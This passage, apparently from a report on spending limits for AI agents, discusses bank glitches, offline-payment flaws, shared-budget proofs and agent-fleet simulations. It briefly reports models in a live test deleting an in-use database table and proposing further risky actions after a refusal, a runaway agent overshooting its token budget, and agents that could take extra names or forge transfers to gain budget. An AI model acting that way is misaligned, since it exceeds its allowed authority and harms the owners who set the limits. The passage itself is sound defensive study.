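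The Commercial Bank of Ethiopia published much more detail about its own failure. On the night of 15 March 2024, customers found they could transfer and withdraw more than their balances. Ethiopia's central bank blamed a routine system update, according to VOA Africa's *Commercial Bank of Ethiopia Recovers Money Lost in Glitch*. The balance check was the missing limit. Any other cap the bank had was high enough for one customer to take 304,000 birr, or about $5,350.

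Shega's *The Commercial Bank of Ethiopia Heist in Figures* (2024) reports that the glitch lasted about five hours and involved 25,761 accounts and 238,000 transactions, totaling 800 million birr, or roughly $14 million. That is about nine transactions per account. Hiiraan Online's *Commercial Bank of Ethiopia scrambles to recover millions after glitch* (2024) reports that the bank took several hours to halt all transactions. At the average rate, halting them an hour earlier would have saved nearly 160 million birr.

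The bank traced almost half of the money to university students, and news of the fault spread on social media. A limit per customer does little to cap the total when so many people can join in. The bank had 40 million customers, so even with a limit of 1,000 birr each, it could in theory have lost 40 billion birr. It would also have needed a limit on the total leaving the bank. A fleet of agents needs a total limit too, because they could all respond to one misleading message at once.

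### Why one bank recovered more than the other

The Ethiopian bank and the New York credit union lost similar dollar amounts, but the Ethiopian bank recovered far more. It recovered 78% of the money within ten days. A few months later it reported recovering 99.13%, according to WardheerNews' *Ethiopia's state owned commercial bank says it has recovered over 99 percent*.

Both institutions could tell which accounts had received the money. The Ethiopian bank began pursuing its customers within days, but the credit union discovered its losses only after weeks of withdrawals. Some of the credit union's members had spent the money on jewellery, alcohol and electronics. The Ethiopian bank's president said cash taken from machines was hard to retrieve, partly because people had already spent some of it.

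The bank said nearly 15,000 people returned money voluntarily, but it also put heavy pressure on customers. It contacted students' parents, published the names and account details of 567 customers who had not paid, and released photographs. Activists and rights groups criticised the public shaming. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of this pressure from that of acting quickly.

Before a loss happens, an organisation may also need to secure its right to recover the money. In *ATM Overdraft Recovery* (1992), a lawyer at the NCUA, the US regulator of federal credit unions, considered a credit union whose computer could not check balances for about half an hour each day. During that time, its cash machines paid up to $100 per request, whatever the balance. Some members overdrew their accounts by as much as $2,000.

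The members' agreement limited withdrawals to $400 in 24 hours. If the machines enforced that limit during the gap, a member needed at least five days to overdraw by $2,000. If they did not, a member could have done it with 20 requests in half an hour.

The lawyer concluded that the credit union could take the money from a member's other accounts, but that its board should first formally adopt this policy and tell members about it, and should not apply it to earlier losses. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent may know which agent made a payment and who received it, but have no right to get the money back unless a contract or the law provides one.

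### Outages in which the limits held

Failures are much more likely to reach the news than outages in which limits worked. In March 2011, cash machines at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent most of a day in offline mode. Banking Day's *CBA recovers systems* describes offline mode as a routine response that lets customers overdraw but keeps the normal withdrawal limits. Some media reports still gave the impression that the machines were pouring out cash.

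The bank had records of all the withdrawals and planned to charge them to customers' accounts, an employee told iTnews (*System error hits CommBank ATMs*). One man took A$1,500 in ten withdrawals from three machines and pleaded guilty within hours of his arrest, according to Banking Day's *Guilty plea follows ATM frenzy*.

Without the rumours, perhaps few people outside the bank would have heard about the outage. Case reports therefore cannot show how often offline limits fail, because they leave out an unknown number of outages in which the limits held and nobody noticed.

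### Restrictions that disappear offline

In the UK, the payment company Square intends its Terminal to accept offline contactless payments only from phones using Apple Pay or Google Pay. A phone can verify its user by fingerprint, face or passcode, which an ordinary plastic card cannot do. In *More is Less* (USENIX Security 2025), Pavlides, Clee and colleagues tested whether this and other restrictions held. They used their own terminals, phones and cards, and built formal models, which let software search for ways to break a system's rules.

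The researchers got the offline terminal to accept plastic cards without a PIN, even for payments above the UK's £100 contactless limit. For Mastercard payments, the general cause was that the terminal could not reach Mastercard's systems, which checked whether the customer had verified their identity. The check worked once the terminal reconnected, but by then a thief could have left with the goods.

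In a later test, the terminal accepted a £25,000 offline payment with no bank-issued card present. The cause this time was the terminal's software, which should have checked a digital signature that a genuine card produces but didn't. The payment failed when the terminal went online.

Square set the default UK limit for an offline payment at £100 and let sellers raise it to £25,000. At the default limit, someone using the same fake card could have taken at most £100 per payment. Limiting the amount can therefore reduce a loss even when the checks on who is paying have failed, though a per-payment limit does not stop someone from paying again.

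Reconnecting did not always expose the problem. In some tests with Visa cards on locked phones, banks and payment networks later accepted payments that exceeded the contactless limit and that the phone's owner had never approved. Their systems had information that could have revealed the problem but did not check it.

Square paused offline contactless payments in the UK while it worked on the first flaws, which it fixed between October 2023 and February 2024. The researchers tested its changes and received a $5,000 reward. They found the £25,000 flaw in software that Square released after those fixes, and reported it in May 2024. Square had still not fixed it when the paper came out, and said it did not believe the later findings increased the risk to buyers and sellers. Mastercard wanted Square to fix the plastic-card problem, although the researchers warned that other offline terminals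 might have the same problem.

A company could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose it allows purchases only from approved suppliers, but its finance software checks purchases against the supplier list only once each morning. The agent can then buy from anyone overnight. The rule limits the agent only if the system that enforces it has the list and checks it before each purchase. The company also needs to retest this after every software update.

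### Who pays when the bank refuses a stored payment

When a bank refuses a stored payment, the shop has usually handed over the goods. According to Stripe's *Collect card payments while offline*, merchants bear the risk and cannot recover the funds if the bank declines the payment. Square's *Process offline payments* also holds sellers responsible, and says Square cannot give them the customer's contact details. Unlike the credit union in New York, a shop may not know who owes it money.

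This gives merchants a reason to set low limits. Adyen, another payment company, requires merchants to set a maximum amount per payment before they can accept any offline, and lets them cap the number of stored payments per terminal, according to its guide *Offline payments*. With limits of £50 and 40 payments, a shop can lose at most £2,000 per terminal before reconnecting.

Adyen reports that banks approve about 95% of stored payments in some industries and a few percentage points more in others. Suppose a shop sells £10,000 of goods offline that cost it £8,000, and banks refuse 5% of the payments by value. The shop receives £9,500 and makes £1,500, whereas it would have made nothing if it had stopped selling. It would break even if banks refused 20%. A shop that paid £9,500 for the same goods would break even at 5%, so it has much more reason to keep its offline limit low.

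Stripe advises merchants to limit the total value of stored payments as well as the size of each one. Its software reports the running total, but the merchant's own app has to refuse further payments when the total gets too high. A merchant who never adds that check has no cumulative limit, only Stripe's maximum of $10,000 per payment.

Liability also makes merchants cautious only if they know they are liable. Square told sellers that it would turn on offline payments in April 2026 unless they opted out, so some may have taken on the risk without deciding to. A company that sells agent software could instead follow Adyen's approach and require the owner to set a limit before the agent can run unattended.

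## What can be guaranteed when a limit is shared without communication

The Commercial Bank of Ethiopia needed a limit on the total money leaving the bank as well as on each customer. A limit on the total is easy to enforce when one counter records every payment, but harder when the people or programs drawing on the total can't reach the counter or each other. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s and have proved which guarantees are possible.

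### Cash machines that lose contact with the bank

The computer scientist Eric Brewer uses cash machines as an example in *A certain freedom* (2010). Banks usually let a machine keep paying out when it loses contact, accepting a bounded risk instead of shutting it down. Suppose an account holds £300 and each disconnected machine pays a customer at most £200. A customer who visits two machines can take £400 and overdraw by £100. With five machines, the overdraft could reach £700.

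The bank later finds the overdraft in its records and tries to recover the money. Brewer thinks most large systems spread over wide areas similarly rely more on audit trails and compensation than on prevention. That is reasonable if compensation works, but many of the New York credit union's members had repaid little or nothing almost a year later.

Brewer is also known for a conjecture from 2000, now called the CAP theorem, about services that run on several computers. Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that if messages between the computers can get lost, no such service can both answer every request and always answer correctly. A computer that has lost contact can't check what the others have done, so it must either risk a wrong answer or not answer.

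Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, apply this to the budgets of AI agents. Suppose a shared limit has room for one more payment, and agents A and B can't communicate. If only A wants to pay, A's enforcement point should approve, because the payment is within the limit. The same is true for B. But if both want to pay, each enforcement point has the same information as when only its own agent wanted to pay, so both approve and the two payments together exceed the limit. To prevent this, at least one enforcement point has to refuse payments that would sometimes have been safe.

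Waiting longer before deciding doesn't solve the problem, because a very slow message looks the same as a lost one.

The conflict matters less when plenty of the limit is left. Gilbert and Lynch describe an airline booking system that can rely on slightly old data while most seats are empty, but needs more accurate data as the plane fills up. If four agents can each spend at most £50 before they next make contact, they can't exceed a shared limit that still has £200 left. In effect, each agent has a £50 share that no other agent can spend.

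### Dividing the total in advance

O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) describes a way to set shares aside within a single database. At the time, a program changing a stock record usually locked it, so nobody else could use it until the program finished. This was impractical when a clerk was on the phone waiting for a customer to decide. O'Neil's method locks only the quantity the customer might buy and leaves the rest available.

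In one of O'Neil's examples, a warehouse has 100 units and a first order sets aside 50. A second order asks for 50, provided that at least 20 remain afterwards. The database refuses, because nothing would remain if both orders went through. The first customer might still cancel, but the database checks each request against the lowest stock that could result. It then accepts a request for 20 units, which leaves at least 30.

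O'Neil compares this to a company closing a deal on several continents. The company moves the money for the deal into a special account, so if a phone line fails halfway through, only that money is stuck and the rest of the business carries on.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a "bounded counter" for databases with copies in several data centres. Each data centre holds the right to use up part of the total without asking the others.

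Suppose a company divides a limit of £1,000 equally among four agents. Agent A spends its whole £250 share, while B spends £90, C spends £40 and D spends nothing. A then tries to make a £60 payment. While A is out of contact, its enforcement point has to refuse the payment, even though the other agents have £620 left between them. Once A can reach D, D can transfer part of its share to A. The table shows how much each agent can still spend.

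| Step | A | B | C | D | In transit | Already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £250 | £250 | £250 | £250 | £0 | £0 |
| A, B and C spend £380 | £0 | £160 | £210 | £250 | £0 | £380 |
| D sends £125 of its share to A | £0 | £160 | £210 | £125 | £125 | £380 |
| A receives it | £125 | £160 | £210 | £125 | £0 | £380 |
| A makes its £60 payment | £65 | £160 | £210 | £125 | £0 | £440 |

Every row adds up to £1,000, and this is the core of the proof that the agents can't overspend. Write T for the total, a, b, c and d for what the four agents can still spend, t for the amount in transit and S for the amount already spent. Then at every step

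a + b + c + d + t + S = T.

This is true at the start, when the four shares add up to T and the other terms are zero. A payment moves money from one agent's share to S. A transfer moves it from the sender's share to t, and then from t to the receiver's share. Each step subtracts and adds the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. The enforcement points block any payment or transfer larger than the agent's remaining share, so no term is negative. S therefore can't exceed T.

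The enforcement point needs to know only its own agent's share to make this check. Nobody else can reduce that share, so the enforcement point can safely rely on it even when its latest information from the other agents is hours old. At worst, it will not yet know about a transfer that would have allowed more spending.

In a transfer, D's share has to fall before A's rises, or both agents could spend the same £125. If the message to A gets lost, neither can spend the money until they establish whether A received it. D can't take the money back after an hour, because the message might still arrive. If the message arrives twice, A mustn't count the transfer twice. Balegas and colleagues prevent this by having each site record the running total it has given to each of the others, so a second message recording that D has given A £125 in total changes nothing.

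Balegas and colleagues tested their design, the bounded counter, in three Amazon data centres in the US and Europe. They set a counter to 6,000 and had clients subtract from it until it ran out. When each client read an ordinary counter and subtracted if the value was positive, the clients together subtracted more than 6,000, and the excess grew with the number of clients. With the bounded counter, they never subtracted more than 6,000.

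### The cost of dividing a limit

The drawback of this guarantee is that an agent may have to stop while other agents still have money to spend. If a company divides a limit equally among n agents and one of them gets all the work, that agent can spend only 1/n of the total before it needs a transfer. The proof requires only that the shares add up to the total, so the company can give larger shares to the agents it expects to be busy, but it will sometimes guess wrong.

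Transferring rights in advance reduces delays. In Balegas and colleagues' design, a site that is running low asks a better-supplied site for half the difference between their shares, and no site gives away more than half of what it has left per request. Under this rule, A could have asked D for £125 as soon as it ran out. Most operations in their test were fast because the sites had usually exchanged rights before they needed them, but delays became more frequent as the total ran out.

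The alternative to dividing the limit is a single counter that every agent checks before it pays. A message's round trip between Amazon's data centres took about 80 to 160 milliseconds, which is long for a busy website but negligible for an agent taking 40 actions an hour. A company whose agents can reliably reach one counter therefore has little reason to divide the limit. Dividing it helps when some agents have to keep working through an outage or run on systems that can't share a counter.

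### Reserving money before acting

A single counter can still fail to keep spending within the limit if agents check it first and update it only after paying. Suppose the limit is £1,000 and the agents have spent £950. Ten agents each want to make a £50 payment at the same moment. Each reads the counter, finds £50 left and pays. Total spending reaches £1,450, although every check was correct when it ran.

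The overshoot is larger if the agents don't know the price in advance and check only whether any money is left. With £999 already spent, ten payments of £50 bring the total to £1,499. In general, if k actions can pass the check before the counter changes, and no action costs more than p, the total can exceed the limit by almost k × p. If each agent also checks that its own action fits, the overshoot is at most (k − 1) × p, because the remaining money covers at least one of the actions.

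Even a lone agent can exceed its limit by nearly one whole action if it learns how much an action uses only afterwards. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a system that gives agents budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and that providers charge for. The paper reports that the system stopped a runaway agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, but only after the agent had used 56,000. Zhu and Wang note that the system checks usage between actions, so a single call to a model can exceed the budget before anyone knows how large the call is.

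The remedy is to reserve the most an action could cost before the agent takes it. The enforcement point checks the balance and subtracts this amount from the limit in one indivisible step, so that no other request can come in between. If the action succeeds, the enforcement point confirms the actual cost and returns the rest. If the action never happens, it releases the whole reservation. Hotels do much the same when they place a hold on a guest's card. An agent booking a room for up to £120 would reserve £120, and if the room cost £95, £25 would go back to the limit.

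If agents must reserve money before paying, the first of the ten to request £50 reserves the last £50 and the other nine are refused. The proof from the previous example still works if the formula includes a term for reserved money.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found that when several sub-agents drew on one budget without reserving, they overspent in all 30 trials. Three more careful designs, including an ordinary counter that locks while it checks and subtracts, never overspent in 30 trials. Khan's own design uses the programming language Rust to reject any program that would copy a budget or spend it twice. A correctly written counter kept to the budget just as well, but Khan's design catches a programmer's mistake before the software runs.

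Khan also collected 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agent software overspent, and 11 of them involved the same race between sub-agents. The catalogue shows that the problem recurs across different projects, but it can't show how common the problem is, because Khan searched specifically for overruns.

Each reservation must cover the most a call could cost, and a cautious estimate of that maximum ties up money. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times what calls cost. With a £100 budget and calls that cost £1 but reserve £5, only 20 calls can run at once, although the budget could pay for 100. The agent gets the extra £4 back after each call, so it can still make nearly all 100 before less than £5 is left and it can't start another. A more exact estimate removed almost all of the excess but added one to two seconds to each call.

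Some actions have no dependable maximum cost. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because their providers bill for hidden reasoning that can exceed the output limit set by the caller. An agent that hires a contractor by the hour without a cap on the bill would have the same problem. Its owner could require the supplier to agree to a maximum, or bar the agent from taking such actions alone.

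### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

When an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, the payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and the reply got lost. Zhu and Wang show how returning the reserved money, even after a long wait, can break the limit.

In one example, an owner sets a limit of two payments and allots one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply is lost, so the controlling software treats A as having failed and makes its allowance available again. B uses that allowance to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments under a limit of two, even though the shares added up correctly at every stage.

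Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for running agents that handles this conservatively. It reserves the maximum use of a resource before it sends a request, and then does one of three things:

- If it can establish that the request never started, it releases the reservation.
- If the request finished, it charges the measured amount.
- If the request may have started but the outcome is unknown, it charges the full maximum unless it has a better measurement.

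The software doesn't treat a timeout or a crash as evidence that nothing happened. It doesn't automatically repeat a request whose outcome is unknown, since that could pay a supplier twice. Zhang applies these rules to quantities such as tool calls, tokens and data transferred, and warns that the counts don't measure money spent. The rules also work for money if the enforcement point knows the most each payment could cost.

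Counting a timed-out payment as spent protects the limit but can stop the agent from working. If an agent with a £500 limit sends five £100 payments and all five time out, it has to stop, although it may have spent nothing. Anyone who can interrupt its connection can halt it this way. The owner can restore the money by asking the payment provider what happened, which is much easier if every request has a unique number and the provider records the result. Zhu and Wang require proof that the provider never accepted the request and never will before the money is restored. Without that proof, the owner has to leave the money reserved or write it off.

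### Sub-agents must not copy the limit

Many agents can start sub-agents to do part of a job. If each sub-agent receives a copy of its parent's limit, the total they can all spend grows with every new sub-agent. A parent with a £500 limit and its four sub-agents can together spend £2,500. If each sub-agent starts four more, the 21 agents can spend £10,500.

One way to prevent this is to split the limit. The parent gives each sub-agent part of its own allowance and can no longer spend that part itself. *Agent Contracts* uses this rule, requiring the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's, and reports no violations in 50 trials. A sub-agent with its own share can keep working when it loses contact with the parent.

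The other way is to share the limit, so that each payment counts toward the limits of the sub-agent and every agent above it. Zhang's software does this. A parent with a £500 limit could give four sub-agents caps of £200 each. The caps add up to £800, but the parent's counter blocks any payment that would take the group over £500. This is more flexible than splitting the limit because a busy sub-agent can use money that a quiet one doesn't need. But every payment has to go through the parent's counter, so sub-agents that lose contact with it have to stop making payments.

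Copying a spending limit to each sub-agent is an easy mistake to make because copying is harmless for most permissions. If a parent agent may buy only from approved suppliers, it can pass that rule to ten sub-agents, and together they still can't buy from anyone else. A budget is different because spending uses it up. Zhu and Wang give the example of AIP, a scheme for passing permissions from one agent to another. Its permissions can include a ceiling in dollars, but the surrounding software has to track what the agents have spent together.

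The same error can occur when agents' results are combined. Suppose two sub-agents pass their results to a reviewing agent, and each reports that £100 of the budget is left. If both mean the same £100, adding the figures gives the reviewer a budget of £200. Money should reach the reviewer only through a transfer that deducts it from wherever it was held before.

### Taking back unused authority

An agent may finish early, crash or stop responding while it still holds part of a limit. An expiry time prevents anyone from using that part months later. In Zhang's software, for example, a permission can have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses.

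An expiry time can stop an agent from spending more of its share, but it doesn't make the unspent part safe to reassign. Suppose agent D has a £250 share that expires at six in the evening, and D is out of contact all day. If the clocks are right and D's enforcement point works, D can't start a payment after six. But it might have spent the whole £250 before then. Until D's records arrive, the owner has to treat the full amount as spent, because giving any of it to another agent could push total spending over the limit.

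Suppose D's records, when they arrive, show £90 spent, a £60 payment with an unknown outcome and £100 unused. The owner can reassign the £100 but has to keep the £60 reserved until someone establishes whether the payment went through.

If the owner can reach the system that makes the payments, it can take back a share before the share expires. Zhu and Wang give each share a version number, which every payment request includes. To take the share back, the owner raises the number at the payment system, which then refuses new requests with the old number. This works even if D is still running and hasn't been told that its authority has ended. Raising the number doesn't cancel payments the system has already accepted, so the owner still has to account for those before reusing the money.

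### Limits on average cost

A different kind of limit applies to an agent's average behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an influential method for doing this while keeping the expected cost of a run below a set level. The expected cost is the average over all the runs the system might have.

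Suppose the limit is £500 on average. In 99 runs out of 100 the agent costs its owner £100, and in the other it costs £40,000. The average is

0.99 × £100 + 0.01 × £40,000 = £499,

so the agent is within its limit. But if the company runs it 100 times, there is a 63% chance of at least one £40,000 loss.

A limit on the average cost gives some protection against extreme losses. If costs can't be negative and average at most £500, then at most one run in 80 can cost £40,000 or more, because 80 × £500 = £40,000. That may still be far too many for a company that would go bankrupt after a single such run.

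Researchers have since developed stricter versions. Some limit the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 1%. In this example that average is £40,000, so the agent would fail. Others show the agent its remaining budget and train it to stay within the limit on every run. These methods address the problem with averages, but they still depend on how the agent behaves after training, when it may meet situations its training didn't cover.

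A hard limit of £500 at an enforcement point doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. It would stop the expensive run at £500 and reduce the average to £104. Training is still useful, because an agent that rarely reaches its limit gets more work done.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the counter reports spending correctly and doesn't lose its records. If an enforcement point crashes and restarts from an old copy of its records, the agent can spend the same money again. Balegas and colleagues assume that sites may crash or lose contact but never misreport their shares. Zhu and Wang allow the agent to be malicious or confused, but they trust the software that stores the budget and the gateway that carries out payments. They also assume that the agent can pay only through the gateway.

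Even if these assumptions are sound, a program may not match the design the proof describes. Zhu and Wang tested a working version by making it crash at awkward moments, and the limit held. They also added a fault that refunded money after a timeout, and their checks detected it. Such tests can find errors but can't rule out others.

An agent can also get more than its share by registering under several names. If a company gives every new agent £250, an agent with four names gets £1,000, much as some New York credit union members may have gained an extra daily limit with each card. If every share comes from one fixed total, extra names can't raise the overall loss, though the agent with four names can still take most of the money. Transfers also need a signature or other proof of origin, because otherwise an agent could forge a message that gives it part of another's share.

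Finally, the limit has to apply to a quantity that can be added up across agents. Two payments of £100 use £200 of a limit, whichever agents make them and in whatever order. Zhu and Wang allow separate limits for different things, such as money, paid calls and disclosures to a particular recipient, but they still add up the amounts within each limit. By default, an agent can't exchange one limit for another. The proof holds whether an owner counts payments at face value or by the loss that would remain after refunds. It would not help if one agent emailed a stranger an account number and another emailed the same stranger the password. Each email might do little harm alone, so preventing the damage would take a rule about the combination, which a count of emails can't provide.

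## What simulations show about budgets for groups of agents

A shared counter can keep a group of agents within a total, but somebody has to decide how much of the total each action uses. Counting a $15,000 purchase at its full price is too strict if the company can cancel it and get most of the money back, while counting only the average loss is too lenient if fifty agents make the same bad purchase on the same day. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with simulated agents and controlled tests of real models.

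### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a fleet, meaning many agents that work for the same organisation. The fleet has fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent has a rate limit and may spend up to $50,000 per order. The company is prepared to lose up to $250,000 in a trading day on orders it can't fully undo.

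The fifty agents usually buy at different times. When a supplier's price alert reaches all of them, it makes sense for each to buy immediately. The alert is a shared trigger, a single event or message that makes many agents take the same action at once.

The simulated day has 1,000 steps. In calm periods, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order at each step. For 50 steps after the alert, the chance rises to 1 in 20. That gives about 24 orders in the calm periods and 125 in the burst. The median order is worth $15,000. After every available refund, reversal or repair, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. The remaining 25% is the residual loss.

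If all 149 orders were worth $15,000, the residual loss would average about $559,000, or 2.2 times what the company can tolerate. In the simulation, it averaged 2.4 times the tolerance because some orders were much larger than the median. The fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, even though every order complied with the individual limits.

### Charging each order to a shared budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a cumulative limit for the whole fleet that counts a charge for each action instead of its price. The charge is a high quantile of the residual loss, here the amount that the loss stays below in 95 out of 100 cases. For the simulated orders, the charge is 52% of the value, so a $15,000 order counts as $7,800 toward the limit, although it loses $3,750 on average.

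Before an order goes out, the enforcement point looks up the charge for that type of action and tries to reserve it. If the charge exceeds what is left in the budget of the agent, its workflow or the company, the enforcement point rejects the order.

A registry that the agent can't edit sets the charge for each action based on its type, which the registry works out from the tool and the request. If the registry can't identify the action, it applies the highest charge that might fit.

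With identical $15,000 orders, the budget has room for 250,000 / 7,800 ≈ 32 orders, and the enforcement point refuses the next one. The real loss on those orders averages 32 × $15,000 × 0.25 = $120,000, which is 0.48 of the tolerance. The simulation also gave about 0.48, and none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance.

The margin comes from charging every order as if it would go unusually badly. When losses are independent, only a few orders go that badly, so the total stays near its average. With 32 identical orders, the total would typically differ from its average by only about $12,000 and would almost never get close to $250,000.

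The researchers then changed the size of the fleet. The figures show the average loss as a multiple of the tolerance.

| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

The figure rose from 2.4 to 48 because the fleet grew twentyfold while the tolerance stayed at $250,000. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss.

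The shared budget also limited how much an attacker could move by splitting $1.5 million into orders below the $50,000 limit. With only individual limits, the attacker moved the full amount, but the shared budget reduced this to $459,000. Splitting the money more finely didn't help, because ten small orders use as much of the budget as one large order for the same total. Losing $459,000 would still be a serious theft, but capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the loss to $200,000.

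A circuit breaker, which stops every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance, did worse. With no delay in observing losses, they ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 steps, they ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as high as with no circuit breaker, because the burst lasted only 50 steps. Instant observation is unrealistic for purchases, since a company finds out what it can recover only after it has tried to cancel.

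### Work that the budget stops

A budget of $250,000 allowed all the routine orders placed before the alert but only 14% of the burst, so the company missed most of its chance to buy before prices rose. The burst used up the budget, and the enforcement point then refused routine orders too until the next budget period. An alert at 10 a.m. could stop all purchasing for the rest of the day.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested two ways to reduce this problem. In the first, an authority outside the fleet could approve up to 50 extra orders per period. This let through 93% of the orders after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure, which the system recorded separately as approved. In the second, each workflow had its own ceiling of 60% of the company's budget. This limited how much a misbehaving workflow could use up, and raised the share of orders an innocent workflow could place from 48% to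 89%.

A company could instead count orders at full price, which needs no estimates of recovery. But in a test that mixed refundable and final transactions, counting only the residual loss (what is left after recovery) allowed 1.8 times as much business at the same level of safety. When the types of transaction were more alike, it allowed 1.2 times as much. For a fleet that handles only one kind of transaction, a plain spending cap may work nearly as well and is much easier to set.

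### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget guarantees that total charges stay within the limit, but whether real losses also stay within it depends on how accurate the charges are. The researchers tested several ways the charges could be wrong.

| Condition | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges, budget equal to the tolerance | None of 300 |
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% |
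| Correct charges, budget twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| The alert also cuts recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but charges rise five steps into the burst | 39% |

Halving the charges and doubling the budget give almost the same result because either change allows 64 orders instead of 32. The average total loss on 64 orders is $240,000, so a total only slightly above average exceeds $250,000.

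It is safer to start with high charges, because owners would notice sooner if they were wrong. When charges were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the business they proposed, which any owner would notice within a day. If charges are too low, owners get no warning until the losses arrive.

The drop in recovery is harder to guard against. Suppose the alert makes every supplier refuse cancellations. Each order in the burst then loses $11,250 on average but uses only $7,800 of the budget. With 32 identical orders, the expected loss passes $250,000 once 18 come from the burst. The budget admitted about 14% of the burst, which is 17 or 18 orders out of 125, so it is not surprising that a little over half the runs lost more than $250,000.

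Raising the charges as soon as the alert arrives would fix this, but there is little time. The burst produces about 2.5 orders per step, so 18 orders take about seven steps, and a detector that needed ten steps was no better than none. A company could instead identify likely triggers in advance, such as price alerts or a supplier's bankruptcy, and raise the charges whenever one appears, without waiting to see how the agents respond.

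### Why the charges don't simply add up

A charge set at the 95th percentile is a form of value-at-risk, a measure long used in banking. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge the measure's known flaw, which is that the value-at-risk of two risks combined can be higher than the sum of their separate values-at-risk.

Suppose a contract has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. If the budget charges each contract its 95% value-at-risk, the charge is zero because the chance of a loss is below 5%. With two independent contracts, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so their joint value-at-risk is $100,000. A budget that adds up the separate charges would allow any number of these contracts. An agent could sign fifty without using any of its budget, with an expected loss of $200,000 and an 87% chance of losing at least $100,000.

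Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, doesn't have this flaw. For one such contract, the worst 5% consists of the 4% in which the company loses $100,000 and 1% in which it loses nothing, so the charge is $80,000. Two contracts together have an expected shortfall of about $103,000, which is less than the $160,000 total for the two measured separately. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets standards for banking regulators, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules so that banks would take better account of rare, large losses.

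Expected shortfall wouldn't have prevented the losses in the price alert, though. For the simulated orders on an ordinary day, it is about 60% of their value, but orders in the burst lost 75% on average. Neither measure helps if the company calculates it from ordinary days and the agents use the budget on a bad day.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies this kind of limit to a single agent's workflow. It describes a system that estimates the risk of extreme loss before each step. If a step would exceed the remaining budget, the system rejects it and has the agent try something else.

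### Pricing one action at a time

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance to set the charges. The software calculates a charge for each proposed action based on how much worse it could turn out than a safe alternative. For example, the safe alternative to a large refund is a draft that a person has to approve, and for deleting a database table it is a log entry recording the proposal. If the charge fits in the remaining budget, the software reserves that amount and lets the action proceed. Otherwise it carries out the safe alternative or asks a person.

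Chen divides the permitted chance of error among all the actions. If the permitted chance is 5% and there are 100 actions, each reserve must be large enough that the loss exceeds it at most 0.05% of the time. The chance that any of the 100 losses exceeds its reserve is then at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%, whether or not the losses are related. This avoids the flaw in the contract example. Each contract's 4% chance of loss is far above 0.05%, so each would need a reserve of the full $100,000.

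However, fewer actions fit in the budget under this rule. For the $15,000 orders in the price-alert simulation, it would raise the charge from 52% of the order's value to about 73%, leaving room for 22 orders instead of 32. The guarantee also holds only if each reserve is right given everything that has happened so far. It would fail if the company had never seen suppliers refuse cancellations and had not allowed for this.

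Chen tested the method in four settings, including customer refunds and database maintenance. Letting through half of the agents' weighted activity required a budget of 289 units for refunds and 6,457 for database maintenance, a 22-fold difference. A company therefore can't assume that a limit that works in one department will work in another.

The two settings also responded differently as the budget rose. In the refund simulation, unrestricted agents lost $302 on average. A budget of 400 allowed 63% of the activity, with an average loss of $52, so the owner could choose a compromise between activity and loss. In the database tests, budgets of up to 5,500 blocked every priced action. At 6,500, agents deleted the table in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to about what it was with no limit. Deleting the table needed a reserve of roughly 6,400, so setting the budget in effect meant deciding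 whether to allow that one action. Cumulative limits are most useful when the risk comes from many small actions.

Chen also ran three models on a live test database, with five runs for each combination of model, task and limit. At a budget of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. At a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models each deleted an in-use table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. After a refusal, the models proposed an average of 1 to 2.5 more risky actions. A limit therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, even from an agent that isn't malicious.

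Splitting a large amount into smaller ones was a problem here too. The software blocked a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675 and the budget was 500. But it allowed ten $50 coupons for the same customer with no reserve, because each was within a cap for small amounts. Chen fixed this by adding up everything promised to one customer within a set period. If the total is E dollars, the reserve is 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50. Ten coupons then need a reserve of 1.5 × (500 − 50) = 675, the same as the refund, and the software checks the whole set before it issues the first.

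This fix works separately for each customer, so a fleet would also need a limit on the company's total, as the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia did.

### Pricing whole jobs for insurance

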